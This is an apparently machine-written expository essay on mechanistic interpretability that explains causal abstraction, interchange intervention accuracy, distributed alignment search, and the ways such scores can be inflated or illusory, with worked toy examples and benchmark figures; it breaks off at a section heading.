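# Can interpretability scores be tied to steering, editing and other uses of a model?

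## How causal abstraction claims are made and scored

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers examine the numbers a trained network produces between its input and output, and try to describe the computation in terms a person can follow. They usually support the description with a score. For example, a team might report that a simple algorithm correctly predicted the results of 88% of the team's experiments on a network.

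Causal abstraction, the theory used to interpret a score like this, sets out the conditions under which a detailed, opaque system implements a simpler, readable one. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) offer it as a foundation for all of mechanistic interpretability and note that researchers have also applied it to weather patterns and human brains.

People want such explanations largely for practical reasons. An introduction from the Stanford AI Lab starts with questions people have about a deployed model, such as whether it treats all groups fairly and whether it is safe to use. It is less clear how a score from an experiment relates to these questions, or whether the score would be more informative if researchers first tied it to a use of the model, such as changing its behaviour or predicting its mistakes.

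### Activations, subspaces and interventions

Most language models today are transformers. A transformer breaks its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position the network computes a vector of numbers, called an activation. In BERT-base, an early language model, the vector has 768 entries. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step from one layer to the next as a sum:

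$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the running total after the attention term is added. The attention term mostly brings in information from other token positions. The MLP term comes from a small network that acts on each position separately. Since every layer adds to the total, information from an early layer can persist into much later ones.

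Each entry of the activation vector is a neuron. Many neurons respond to several concepts that look unrelated to a human, so researchers often work with directions in activation space, which combine many neurons, and with subspaces, which are sets of such directions. Any activation splits in exactly one way into a component inside a given subspace and a component at right angles to it. This lets researchers change the first component without changing the second.

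In an intervention, the experimenter runs the network up to some layer, overwrites all or part of an activation, and then runs the remaining layers. The experimenter can read and set every number in a neural network exactly, whereas such experiments on brains or economies are crude at best.

### Why reading a property is not enough

Probing takes less work and needs no intervention. The researcher collects activations for inputs that have some property (such as being in the past tense) and for inputs that lack it, then trains a small classifier, called a probe, to tell them apart. If the probe does well on new inputs, the activations contain information about the property.

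If a probe can recover a property from a network's activations, that does not show that the network uses the property. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) tested this with synthetic data in which one property of the inputs was random noise, unrelated to the task. Probes still recovered that property with accuracy well above chance, even though it could not have helped the network perform the task.

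A flexible enough probe may also construct the property itself out of unrelated signals. The standard check, as Barez and colleagues describe it, is to train the same sort of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real property. A large difference is good evidence that the information is in the activations, but it doesn't show that the network uses that information. Testing this requires changing the part of the activation that seems to carry the property and seeing whether the output changes in the right way.

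### The interchange intervention

The high-level model defines what counts as "the right way". It is the simple algorithm that the researcher thinks the network implements, written as a causal model. A causal model is a set of named variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables.

The Stanford AI Lab introduction uses a network that adds three numbers. One hypothesis, or high-level model, is that the network first adds the first two numbers to get an intermediate value, S1, and then adds the third. The base prompt, the input whose run the experimenter will change, is (1, 3, 5), so S1 is 4 and the total is 9. The source prompt, which supplies the replacement value, is (4, 5, 6), so its S1 is 9. When the high-level model is run on the base prompt with S1 set to 9, it outputs 9 + 5 = 14, which is not the correct total for either input.

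The researcher then makes the matching change in the network. Suppose a neuron seems to play the role of S1. The researcher records its value on (4, 5, 6), writes that value into the run on (1, 3, 5), and checks the output. This is an interchange intervention, often called activation patching. If the network outputs 14, that is some evidence that the neuron stands for S1.

Causal abstraction holds when the match is perfect. Let $\tau$ be the function that translates states of the network into values of the high-level variables. The high-level model $H$ is a causal abstraction of the network $N$ if, for every input $x$ and every intervention $i$ that has a translation,

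$$\tau(N_i(x)) = H_{\tau(i)}(\tau(x))$$

If a high-level model is a causal abstraction of a network, intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same outcome as translating first and then intervening on the high-level model. Researchers test this with interchange interventions because the translation of an intermediate activation is defined only for values that some real input produces.

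Perfect matches are rare in networks trained on complicated tasks, so researchers count how often the two sides agree. For a set $D$ of pairs of base prompt $b$ and source prompt $s$, the interchange intervention accuracy is

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D} \mathbf{1}\{N_{\mathrm{swap}}(b,s) = H_{\mathrm{swap}}(b,s)\}$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if the two outputs agree after the swap and 0 if they do not. What counts as agreement depends on the task, as *PLOT* (2026) makes explicit; for a classifier it would normally be the same label. If base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy. With different inputs it is a harder test, and a network can solve its task perfectly and still score badly. Note also that IIA is an average over $D$, so it can change when the researcher chooses different pairs.

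### Finding the right subspace

All of this assumes an alignment map, a function that specifies which part of the activations represents each variable. Early work matched variables to groups of neurons by searching through the possible matches one by one. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a tiny network to show why this can fail.

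The network computes the logical "and" of two inputs, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Its two neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" if the neurons sum to more than 1.8. On the base prompt (0, 1) the neurons are about (−0.34, 0.94). On the source prompt (1, 1) they are about (0.60, 1.28). If the first neuron stood for the first input, copying its value from source to base would make both inputs true, and the network should output "true". Instead, the sum becomes 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is below 1.8, so the network outputs "false".

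The hypothesis about the algorithm was fine. The mistake was to look for the variable in a single neuron, when it lies along a direction that mixes both. To swap a variable of this kind, let $R$ be a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the subspace. Then $P = RR^\top$ projects any activation onto the subspace, and the interchange intervention is

$$h_{\mathrm{new}} = P\,h_{\mathrm{source}} + (I-P)\,h_{\mathrm{base}}$$

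The new activation takes its component inside the subspace from the source and the rest from the base. In the example, the right direction is (0.94, 0.34). The source's component along it is 1 and the base's is 0, so the swap gives (−0.34, 0.94) + (0.94, 0.34) = (0.60, 1.28). The sum is now 1.88 and the output is "true", as the high-level model predicts.

In a real network nobody knows the direction in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, learns it by gradient descent:

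1. Choose a high-level model, and a variable in it to locate. The network is already trained, and its weights stay fixed throughout.
2. Build pairs of base and source prompts. For each pair, run the interchange intervention on the high-level model and record its output. This is the expected answer.
3. Choose a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions for the subspace. Start from a random orthogonal matrix, carry out the swap in the network, compare the output with the expected answer, and adjust the matrix to reduce the error. Repeat over many pairs.
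4. Measure IIA on pairs that played no part in the training.

Gradient descent does not make the choices in step 3, so researchers usually try several layers and sizes. The orthogonal matrix limits the search to rotations of the activation space. This limit matters because almost any network can be matched to any algorithm when alignment maps are unrestricted, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*.

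Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, credits a 2023 paper by Zhengxuan Wu and others with scaling DAS up to large language models. One way to reduce the number of learned parameters is to learn only the subspace instead of the full rotation. For two dimensions out of 512, this takes about a thousand parameters instead of 262,144. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applies this reduced form of DAS to Llama, Meta's family of language models.

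### A worked example

The task that Geiger, Wu and colleagues used to demonstrate DAS is hierarchical equality. The input is four items, and the correct output is the truth value of

$$(x_1 = x_2) = (x_3 = x_4)$$

The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious high-level model has two intermediate variables, "left equality" and "right equality", and outputs whether they have the same value.

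In the base prompt (A, A, B, B), left equality and right equality are both true, and the output is "true" because they match. In the source prompt (C, D, E, F), the first two items differ and so do the last two, so both equalities are false and the output is again "true". When the source's value of left equality is put into the base, left equality becomes false, right equality stays true, and the high-level model outputs "false".

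This is a demanding prediction because both original inputs have the answer "true". If the subspace carried only the network's final answer, the swap would replace one "true" with another and the output would not change. The output should flip only if the subspace carries the left comparison and later layers combine it with the right one.

If a researcher runs 100 interventions like this and the network's output matches the high-level model's in 88 of them, IIA is 0.88. Swaps that had no effect would still score about 0.50 if base and source agree on left equality in half the pairs, because the network would repeat its answer for the base prompt, which is correct whenever they agree. The 0.88 should therefore be compared with 0.50 rather than zero. With 100 pairs, it also has a sampling error of about three percentage points.

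The actual experiment happens to contain a 0.88 too. The network was a small feed-forward one with three layers, which solved the task with 100% accuracy on inputs it had not seen. The researchers ran DAS with three different high-level models, all of which give correct answers to the task. These are the scores at the first layer of a version with 16 neurons per layer, by the number of dimensions allotted to each variable:

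| Intermediate variables in the high-level model | 1 dimension | 2 dimensions | 8 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right equality | 0.88 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Left equality only | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Identity of the first item | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

Comparing the rows is probably more informative than reading any single entry. The third row is good evidence that the network does not store the first item and leave all the comparing until later, although a network that did so would produce the same outputs. The first two rows do not conflict, since a network that computes both equalities also computes the left one. The score also depends on the layer. With eight dimensions per variable, the score for both equalities falls from 1.00 at the first layer to 0.57 at the second and 0.50 at the third, presumably because the network has by then merged the two comparisons into an answer. Searching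 over groups of whole neurons gave a score of at most 0.60 at the first layer.

These figures are somewhat inflated because each is the best of three runs. They were also measured on the training pairs, but with 640,000 pairs and at most 256 matrix entries to fit, overfitting is unlikely to have raised them much. More recent work such as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports IIA on new pairs.

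### Other scores, and two uses

IIA is one of several scores in common use. Probe accuracy measures whether a property can be read off the activations. Circuit faithfulness measures how well a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections, accounts for the behaviour it is supposed to produce. The researcher replaces the activations outside the circuit with ones from a reference run and measures how much of the behaviour survives. Barez and colleagues put the typical figure at 60–80% of the variance in behaviour. Sparse autoencoders translate an activation into a long list of features, only a few of them active at once, and then rebuild the activation from the list. Reconstruction error is the distance between the original and rebuilt vectors. A low error means the features have preserved most of what was in the activation, but it doesn't show what each feature stands for.

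These scores are hard to compare because they measure different things on different scales, but people want to use the methods behind them for some of the same purposes, such as steering and editing. Steering means changing activations while the model runs to change its behaviour, most simply by adding a fixed vector at some layer. Editing means changing the model's weights to change a specific behaviour or a stored fact. Someone who knows nothing about IIA could check whether either one worked, for example by testing whether the model has become more honest or has stopped repeating an outdated fact.

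An interchange intervention closely resembles steering, since it changes a model's output by changing an activation, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that steering can be described in terms of causal abstraction. But an interchange intervention is meant to test a prediction on selected pairs of inputs, usually from a narrow task with a known algorithm. Someone steering a model wants to produce a particular change on whatever inputs the model receives, while leaving the rest of its behaviour as it was.

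Suppose a team finds a subspace in a language model that seems to encode a variable, such as whether the model treats a statement as true, and reports an IIA of 0.88 on held-out pairs. They could claim that the model implements their algorithm, that it does so approximately, or only that the subspace affects the output in the cases they tried. They could also try to use the subspace to make the model more honest or to predict when it will make a mistake. Which of these claims and uses does an IIA of 0.88 support?

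## What a high interchange score does and does not show

A useless intervention scores about 0.50 on hierarchical equality, but this floor varies by task, so researchers have to measure it for each one. It also helps to know the score from copying the whole activation, which involves no claim about where in the activation the variable lies.

### The floor and the ceiling

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) presents the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a shared set of tasks, language models and prompt pairs for comparing methods. In one task, the language model is asked a question such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?" and has to answer with the letter of one of four colours labelled A to D. The high-level model first finds the position of the correct option, from first to fourth, and then looks up the letter at that position. The variable to locate is the position.

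Suppose the correct answer in the base prompt is brown, the fourth option, labelled D. In the source prompt, the options are labelled Q, R, S and T, and the second is correct, so the answer is R. If a subspace holds only the correct option's position, copying it from source to base should make the language model answer B, the letter of the base prompt's second option. If it holds the letter, the model should answer R.

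The benchmark averages the score over pairs that differ in position, labels, or both. The table gives IIA in percent for the position variable in three small language models, averaged over layers, with the best layer's score in parentheses. The figures for the full vector and DAS are from the benchmark. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) reprints them and adds those for the random subspace.

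| What the experimenter swaps | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random subspace | 33 (33) | 33 (33) | 33 (33) |
| Full vector | 44 (77) | 46 (68) | 49 (99) |
| Subspace found by DAS | 77 (93) | 77 (91) | 78 (100) |

The random subspace has 16 dimensions, as many as the one DAS learns, and scores 33% even though swapping it presumably changes almost nothing. This is probably because a third of the pairs differ only in their labels, so both prompts have the same correct position and the swap should leave the answer unchanged. A swap that copied the letter instead of the position would also score about 33%, since it would be right only where both prompts have the same labels.

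Copying the full vector replaces the entire activation at one layer and token position. A learned subspace can score higher than this, because the full vector also copies things that should stay as they were, such as the letter. On Gemma-2, DAS reaches 93% at its best layer and the full vector 77%, which is good evidence that the learned subspace separates the position from other information. On Qwen-2.5, the same comparison is 100% against 99%. A paper could truthfully report a perfect IIA for a 16-dimensional subspace of Qwen-2.5 without mentioning that copying the full vector at some layer does almost as well.

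The full vector is certain to succeed for some variables. The benchmark also tests how well methods locate the answer letter. At the best layer of Gemma-2, the full vector scores 100% on this test and DAS scores 97%. Mueller and colleagues point out that the full vector is logically guaranteed to succeed at the last layer and last token, because that activation determines the next word. Its score is therefore the least informative in the comparison, although it is the highest.

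The score is also limited by how well the language model does the task. The benchmark removes this limit by dropping every pair in which the model gets either prompt wrong, so 100% is attainable. As a result, the scores provide no evidence about the model's mistakes. This omission matters little for the colour questions, which Gemma-2 always answers correctly, but it matters a good deal for two-digit addition, where the model is right 65% of the time.

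Addition also shows why the floor is worth measuring. The variable is the carry, which is 1 if the ones digits add up to 10 or more and 0 otherwise. In half the pairs the swap should always change the answer, and in the other half it should change the answer about half the time, so an intervention that does nothing should score about 25%. Muratore and Mathis measured 26% for a random subspace. DAS scores 35% at the best layer of Gemma-2, the same as the full vector. Without the floor, that 35% could be mistaken for evidence that the network partly implements carrying. Mueller and colleagues describe the Gemma-2 results as at chance and the Llama-3.1 results, where DAS reaches 65%, as only faint signs of success.

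Mueller and colleagues also tested methods that choose among ready-made features. For the position variable in Gemma-2, selecting individual neurons scored 84% at the best layer, and selecting sparse autoencoder features scored 65%. Across the benchmark, DAS generally did best, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than neurons. The comparison is not entirely fair, because only DAS adjusts its directions to maximise the score.

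Small differences between these numbers deserve little attention. In Muratore and Mathis's experiments on the colour questions, each pair of prompts accounts for 0.8 percentage points. The best-layer figures are also the highest of many attempts across all layers and several token positions.

### The mix of pairs

The 33% floor is one instance of a more general problem with IIA, which is that it averages over two different demands. In some pairs the swap should change the answer, and in others it should leave the answer alone. Let $u$ be the share of pairs in which the answer should stay the same, $k$ the share of those in which it does, and $c$ the share of the remaining pairs in which it changes as predicted. Then

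$$\mathrm{IIA} = u\,k + (1-u)\,c$$

Suppose an intervention should leave the answer unchanged on 60% of input pairs and flip it on the other 40%. If it succeeds on all of the first group and half of the second, its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, even though the experimenter can flip the answer in only half the cases where it should flip. An intervention with no effect would score 0.6, because it would leave every answer unchanged.

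A very different intervention can also score 0.8 on these pairs. If it flips every answer it should flip but also changes a third of the answers it should leave alone, its IIA is 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 1, or about 0.8. The difference matters a lot for steering, because the first intervention is weak and the second has side effects.

If one assumes that the swap never disturbs an answer it should leave alone ($k = 1$), the rate of control follows from the score:

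$$c = \frac{\mathrm{IIA} - u}{1 - u}$$

For hierarchical equality with $u = 0.5$, an IIA of 0.88 corresponds to control in 76% of the pairs that matter. For the position variable in Gemma-2, the best DAS score of 93% corresponds to control in about 90% of them. But the assumption behind these conversions is often doubtful, and anyone who has run the experiment can easily report $k$ and $c$ separately.

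RAVEL, one of the benchmark's tasks, uses prompts about attributes of cities, such as continent and language. Swapping the continent of Paris for that of Tokyo should change the model's answer about the continent but not its answer about the language. These two requirements have equal weight, because half the base prompts test the swapped attribute and half test others. Replacing the full vector, which changes every attribute at once, scores 48% for the continent in Gemma-2, averaged over layers. An intervention with no effect would score about the same, while DAS scores 75%. The full vector would probably have scored much higher if every pair had tested the swapped attribute.

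The choice of pairs can also make a subspace appear to hold one variable when it holds another. Mueller and colleagues found this when they looked for the carry in two-digit addition. They first used pairs that differ in whether there is a carry, such as base 17 + 75 = 92 and source 11 + 71 = 82. The source's carry is 0, so putting it into the base gives a tens digit of 1 + 7 + 0 = 8 and a predicted answer of 82. On such pairs, the carry seemed to be in the middle layers of Llama-3.1, at the last token.

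However, 82 is also the correct answer to the source prompt, so a subspace that holds the tens digit of the answer, and no information about carrying, would pass this test every time. Using an unrelated sum as the source can distinguish the two possibilities. With 17 + 25 = 42 as the base and 30 + 47 = 77 as the source, copying the carry should give 32, while copying the tens digit of the answer should give 72. When Mueller and colleagues switched to random pairs of this kind, the apparent success disappeared, and they concluded that the subspace had probably held the tens digit.

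### What happens when the alignment map is unrestricted

So far the alignment map has been linear, as it is in DAS. The definition of causal abstraction does not require this. Sutter and colleagues ask what follows if the map can be any one-to-one function of the activations at each layer. Their main theorem is that any algorithm that solves a task is then a perfect abstraction of any network that solves the same task. "Perfect" means that the network matches the algorithm after every possible interchange intervention, so IIA is 100% on any set of pairs. The theorem rests on five assumptions:

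1. It is possible to list the inputs one after another (in mathematical terms, they are countable). This is true of all finite texts.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
3. At every layer, and for every possible output, some activation makes the network give that output, with no tie for first place.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in an order that respects the algorithm, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
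5. The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second holds almost surely for transformers with random initial weights, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in principle for language models with large vocabularies, but seems to hold in practice.

The proof constructs the map layer by layer, starting with the activations that actual inputs produce. There are only countably many of these but uncountably many real numbers, so the map can give each activation a set of coordinates, none of which it shares with any other activation. Any one coordinate is then enough to identify the input and work out the value of any variable.

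The proof then deals with swaps. Suppose a layer has two coordinates, and the first stands for the variable. The base prompt has coordinates (0.12, 0.57) and the source prompt has (0.83, 0.31). After the swap they are (0.83, 0.57), a combination that no real input produces. But 0.83 occurs only for this source and 0.57 only for this base, so whoever constructs the map can work out what the algorithm would output for this swap. If that output is "false", they define the map so that (0.83, 0.57) translates back into an activation from which the network outputs "false". The third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists. There are infinitely many, so the map can always use one it has not already used and remain one-to-one.

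In this construction, the map computes the whole algorithm, and the network only has to be able to produce each output from some activation. Sutter and colleagues describe this as a form of extreme overfitting. They note that the theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, or that a learned map would work on new inputs.

### Fitting algorithms to untrained networks

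To find out how far this happens in practice, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network, which can represent complicated one-to-one functions. They trained it the same way and measured IIA on held-out pairs.

On the hierarchical equality task, linear maps showed the familiar fall in IIA in the deeper layers. With non-linear maps, IIA was close to perfect at every layer. The fall is therefore evidence about what a linear map can extract from each layer, and it doesn't show that deeper layers lack the information. However, the most complex maps also reached over 80% IIA on an untrained network with random weights.

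The same experiments contain a partial exception. For the high-level model that stores the identity of the first item, IIA stayed near 50% even with the non-linear map, although the theorem implies that a perfect map should exist. The map reached an IIA above 99% on its training pairs when there were 1,000 of them, but could not get above 55% when there were 1.28 million. The paper suggests that the map lacked the capacity for so complicated a function. The theorem covers any algorithm, but some algorithms are still much harder to fit than others with maps of a realistic size.

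The experiments on language models used indirect object identification, a task in which the model completes sentences such as "Anna and Ben found a map. Ben gave it to", where the right answer is "Anna". The high-level model has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second name, and it outputs the other name. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Researchers can download versions of these models from different stages of training.

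Only the two larger models learn to identify indirect objects, yet the non-linear maps gave near-perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for randomly initialised models of every size. For the 410-million-parameter model, IIA with the most complex map stayed near-perfect throughout training, although the model only starts to get the task right around step 3,000. A model with random weights cannot do the task, so the map must have supplied most of the solution.

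In these experiments, the training and test sets had different sentences but overlapping names. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names, the non-linear map no longer worked on the randomly initialised model. It still gave a perfect IIA on the fully trained model, and a linear map gave a reasonably high one. This suggests that the map for the random model had memorised facts about particular names, and that testing a map on new kinds of input is one way to detect such memorisation.

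### Why linear maps help, and what they assume

The obvious response is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues provide some good evidence for this in an experiment where they knew which algorithm the network used. The input is six items in three pairs. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ stand for whether the items in the first, second and third pair are equal. The correct answer is

$$(a \wedge b) \vee (b \wedge c) = b \wedge (a \vee c)$$

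where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or". The two sides always agree, but they suggest different algorithms. The left-hand algorithm computes "$a$ and $b$" and "$b$ and $c$" as intermediate variables, while the right-hand one computes "$b$" and "$a$ or $c$". The researchers trained one network to hold the left-hand variables in its second layer and another to hold the right-hand ones.

With linear maps, each network scored a perfect IIA at that layer for the algorithm it had learned. For the other algorithm, the left-hand network scored about 0.75 and the right-hand network about 0.65. With non-linear maps, both algorithms scored close to 1.00 on both networks. At least in this case, linear maps could distinguish two algorithms that no test of ordinary inputs and outputs could.

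The losing algorithms also scored high. The researchers had chosen pairs so that the answer should change half the time, which puts the floor at about 0.50. An algorithm that they had not trained into the network reached an IIA of 0.75, halfway from that floor to a perfect score. Some of this is probably a real partial match, since the variables overlap ($b$ is true whenever "$a$ and $b$" is true). Still, a team that finds an IIA of 0.88 for its favourite algorithm would do well to test a rival algorithm on the same network before drawing conclusions.

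In the Pythia experiments, too, linear maps followed the model's ability more closely, and came close to perfect IIA only once the model had finished training. Sutter and colleagues say this makes them lean intuitively towards the view that the network stores its variables linearly, but they cannot justify this formally. They add that a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so even a linear map may itself learn some of the task.

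Some networks seem to store information non-linearly. Linear maps will miss that information, but more complicated maps may find algorithms that are not there. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They conclude that causal abstraction is not enough for understanding a network unless one adds an assumption about how the network encodes information. They recommend using linear maps when there is reason to think the relevant features are linear, and otherwise accepting some trade-off between the map's accuracy and its complexity. They offer no principled way to set that trade-off. Researchers had the same argument about how powerful a probe should be, and never settled it.

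The failed search for the carry variable illustrates the dilemma. Mueller and colleagues think that the language models may have no such variable, or may encode it non-linearly, and they hope that more complex feature spaces will do better. They may be right, but the theorem suggests that a complex enough map would find a carry variable whether or not the model had one. A higher score from such a map would therefore not be enough to show that the model has the variable.

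### The right output by the wrong route

With a linear map, swapping a subspace can change the output exactly as predicted without altering the part of the activation that the network normally uses, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*

A network with three neurons is enough to see how. Let $v$ be a variable that is either 1 or −1.

- The first neuron holds $v$, and the output depends on it.
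- The second neuron also holds $v$, but no later layer reads it.
- The third neuron is 0 on every input, although later layers would respond if it were anything else.

The output is $h_1 + 2h_3$. Since $h_3$ is always 0 in ordinary use, the output is simply $v$.

Suppose a base prompt with $v = -1$ has activation (−1, −1, 0), a source prompt with $v = 1$ has activation (1, 1, 0), and the search finds the direction (0, 0.71, 0.71), which mixes the second and third neurons and gives no weight to the first. The base has a component of −0.71 along this direction and the source has 0.71. Replacing the base's component with the source's adds (0, 1, 1) to the base activation, giving (−1, 0, 1). The output is −1 + 2 × 1 = 1, the same as if $v$ had changed to 1.

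The swap works for every pair of inputs, so IIA is 100%, but the first neuron, which is the only one that matters in ordinary use, still holds −1. Swapping only the second neuron has no effect because it has no connection to the output, and swapping only the third has no effect because it is 0 in both prompts. Swapping along a direction that mixes the two works because the second neuron differs between the prompts, and the swap turns that difference into a change in the third neuron, which can affect the output. In Makelov and colleagues' terms, the second neuron is causally disconnected and the third belongs to a dormant parallel pathway.

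The correct direction, (1, 0, 0), also has an IIA of 100%. The two directions are equally good for flipping the output, at least on these inputs, but the network normally computes its answer through only the correct one. Makelov and colleagues make the same point more generally. Researchers had used subspace interventions both to manipulate behaviour and to identify the features responsible for it, but an intervention can achieve the first aim without the second.

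In the toy network, a careful experimenter could find the mistake in two ways. After the misleading swap, the third neuron is 1, a value it never has on a real input. And if the experimenter removes the second neuron from the direction because nothing reads it, the remaining direction is (0, 0, 1), and swapping along it has no effect. These checks are harder in a large language model, since nobody knows in advance which directions later layers ignore. Makelov and colleagues discuss what additional evidence would justify trusting a subspace intervention, and they do not conclude that such interventions are unsuitable for interpretability.

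Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argue that under Makelov and colleagues' definition, intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions, so a search for illusions can reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept. They also argue that the illusions found in practice are artefacts of how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the subspaces.

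The toy network shows how such a test could reject too many directions. The direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) includes the idle second neuron, so a strict rule against directions with idle parts would exclude it. But a swap along it turns (−1, −1, 0) into (1, 1, 0), which is the source's activation, and the output changes through the normal pathway. Many directions that DAS finds might be like this, because its training objective doesn't penalize including neurons that have no effect.

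The arithmetic above seems enough to establish that the illusion can occur. The dispute is over how often it occurs in real networks with sensible training, and which cases should be called illusions. The two sides' positions were also fairly close. Wu and colleagues credit the original paper with advancing the field, and Atticus Geiger co-wrote both their reply and the 2024 conference version of the illusion paper.

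### Several algorithms for one network

The toy network has two different subspaces that fit one high-level model perfectly. Two different high-level models can also fit one network. According to Sutter and colleagues, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), by Maxime Méloux and others, established both points, showing that a network's causal abstraction need not be unique.

The Stanford AI Lab uses the example of adding three numbers. Suppose a network stores the numbers in three neurons and adds them all in a single step. The original hypothesis was that the network first computes S1, the sum of the first two numbers. A rival hypothesis is that it first computes S2, the sum of the last two, and then adds the first.

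The base prompt is again (1, 3, 5) and the source is (4, 5, 6). S1 is 4 in the base and 9 in the source, so swapping it should give 9 + 5 = 14. The direction for S1 weights the first two neurons equally, so the swap adds 2.5 to each. This gives (3.5, 5.5, 5), and the network outputs 14. Under the rival hypothesis, S2 is 8 in the base and 11 in the source, so swapping it should give 1 + 11 = 12. The swap adds 1.5 to each of the last two neurons, which gives (1, 4.5, 6.5), and the network outputs 12.

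Both hypotheses make correct predictions for this pair and, by the same calculation, for any other, so both have an IIA of 100%. The maps are linear, the subspaces are one-dimensional, and neither swap relies on a dormant pathway. Yet the network computes neither sum first. It has directions that behave like S1 and S2 when an experimenter changes them, which is all the score measures. A researcher who had tested only the first hypothesis might well have reported that the network begins by adding the first two numbers, and no further interchange interventions on S1 would have revealed the error.

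## The argument for judging explanations by what they let us do

Several researchers have proposed looking for evidence outside interchange experiments, by trying to do something useful with an explanation. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion in two parts:

1. A score compares an explanation with a standard that interpretability researchers chose, such as agreement with a high-level model on a set of prompt pairs.
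2. Empty explanations have met such standards. An explanation is empty if it would have looked just as good had the network learned nothing relevant.
3. An empty explanation should fail when someone tries to use it for a purpose outside interpretability.
4. So success in use is evidence that the finding is real, and the size of the success indicates how much the finding matters.

The third premise does most of the work, and it is really a claim about probabilities. By Bayes' rule, a success changes the odds that an explanation is real rather than empty:

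$$\text{odds after success} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{success}\mid\text{real})}{P(\text{success}\mid\text{empty})}$$

Suppose a real explanation would succeed at some task 60% of the time and an empty one 10% of the time. A success then multiplies the odds that the explanation is real by 6, and a failure multiplies them by 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. If an empty explanation would instead succeed 50% of the time, a success multiplies the odds by only 1.2.

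In 2017, before today's language models, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed application-grounded evaluation, in which people try out an explanation on the real task it is meant to help with. Orgad, Barez and colleagues cite them in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) for the warning that, without clear criteria, researchers may favour methods that appeal to intuition over methods of practical value.

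The argument also draws on the philosopher James Woodward, who holds that explaining an outcome means, roughly, knowing how it would change if one manipulated its causes. This view supports experimenting on networks, but it doesn't by itself favour judging explanations by practical use over judging them by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), because an interchange intervention is already a manipulation. Someone who can predict its result has arguably met Woodward's condition.

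### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

The best-known evidence for the second premise comes from image classifiers. A saliency map marks the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to the classifier's decision, and researchers often judged these maps by whether they looked right. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2018) tested whether the maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the maps before and after.

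Some methods passed this test. The plain gradient map, which shows how sensitive the classifier's output is to each pixel, changed as the weights did. Guided Backprop, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave nearly the same map no matter how much of the network was random. A second test used networks trained on images with shuffled labels, which they could only memorise. On pictures of handwritten digits, Guided Backprop still marked most of the digit as relevant. Its maps look much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no trained model.

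Two other methods, integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input, gave mixed results. A viewer could still make out a bird in their maps after the researchers had randomised many layers. But the signs of the values had changed, and the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Without measuring the correlation, people looking at the pictures would probably have missed the problem.

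Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each feature, and the feature's score measured how well a language model could use that description to judge which tokens activate the feature. The scores for the trained and random versions of the largest Pythia model overlapped, while the random versions of the smallest model scored lower than the trained one.

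The score does measure something, since it fell to near chance when the researchers replaced each token's usual embedding with fresh random noise. Most likely, a random network preserves some of the structure of its input text, and a description can capture this. Features from the random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens. In the trained networks, features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, but the headline score did not reflect this change.

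*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects such cases for saliency methods, probes, sparse autoencoders, circuits and, citing Sutter and others, causal abstraction. The title refers to a similar false positive in a 2009 study, where a standard analysis of a dead salmon's brain scans found regions responding to human emotions.

So the second premise seems secure. However, Adebayo and colleagues found the problem with a control experiment, without using a saliency map for anything. One could conclude that interpretability needs better controls rather than practical applications.

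### Illusory findings and unimportant ones

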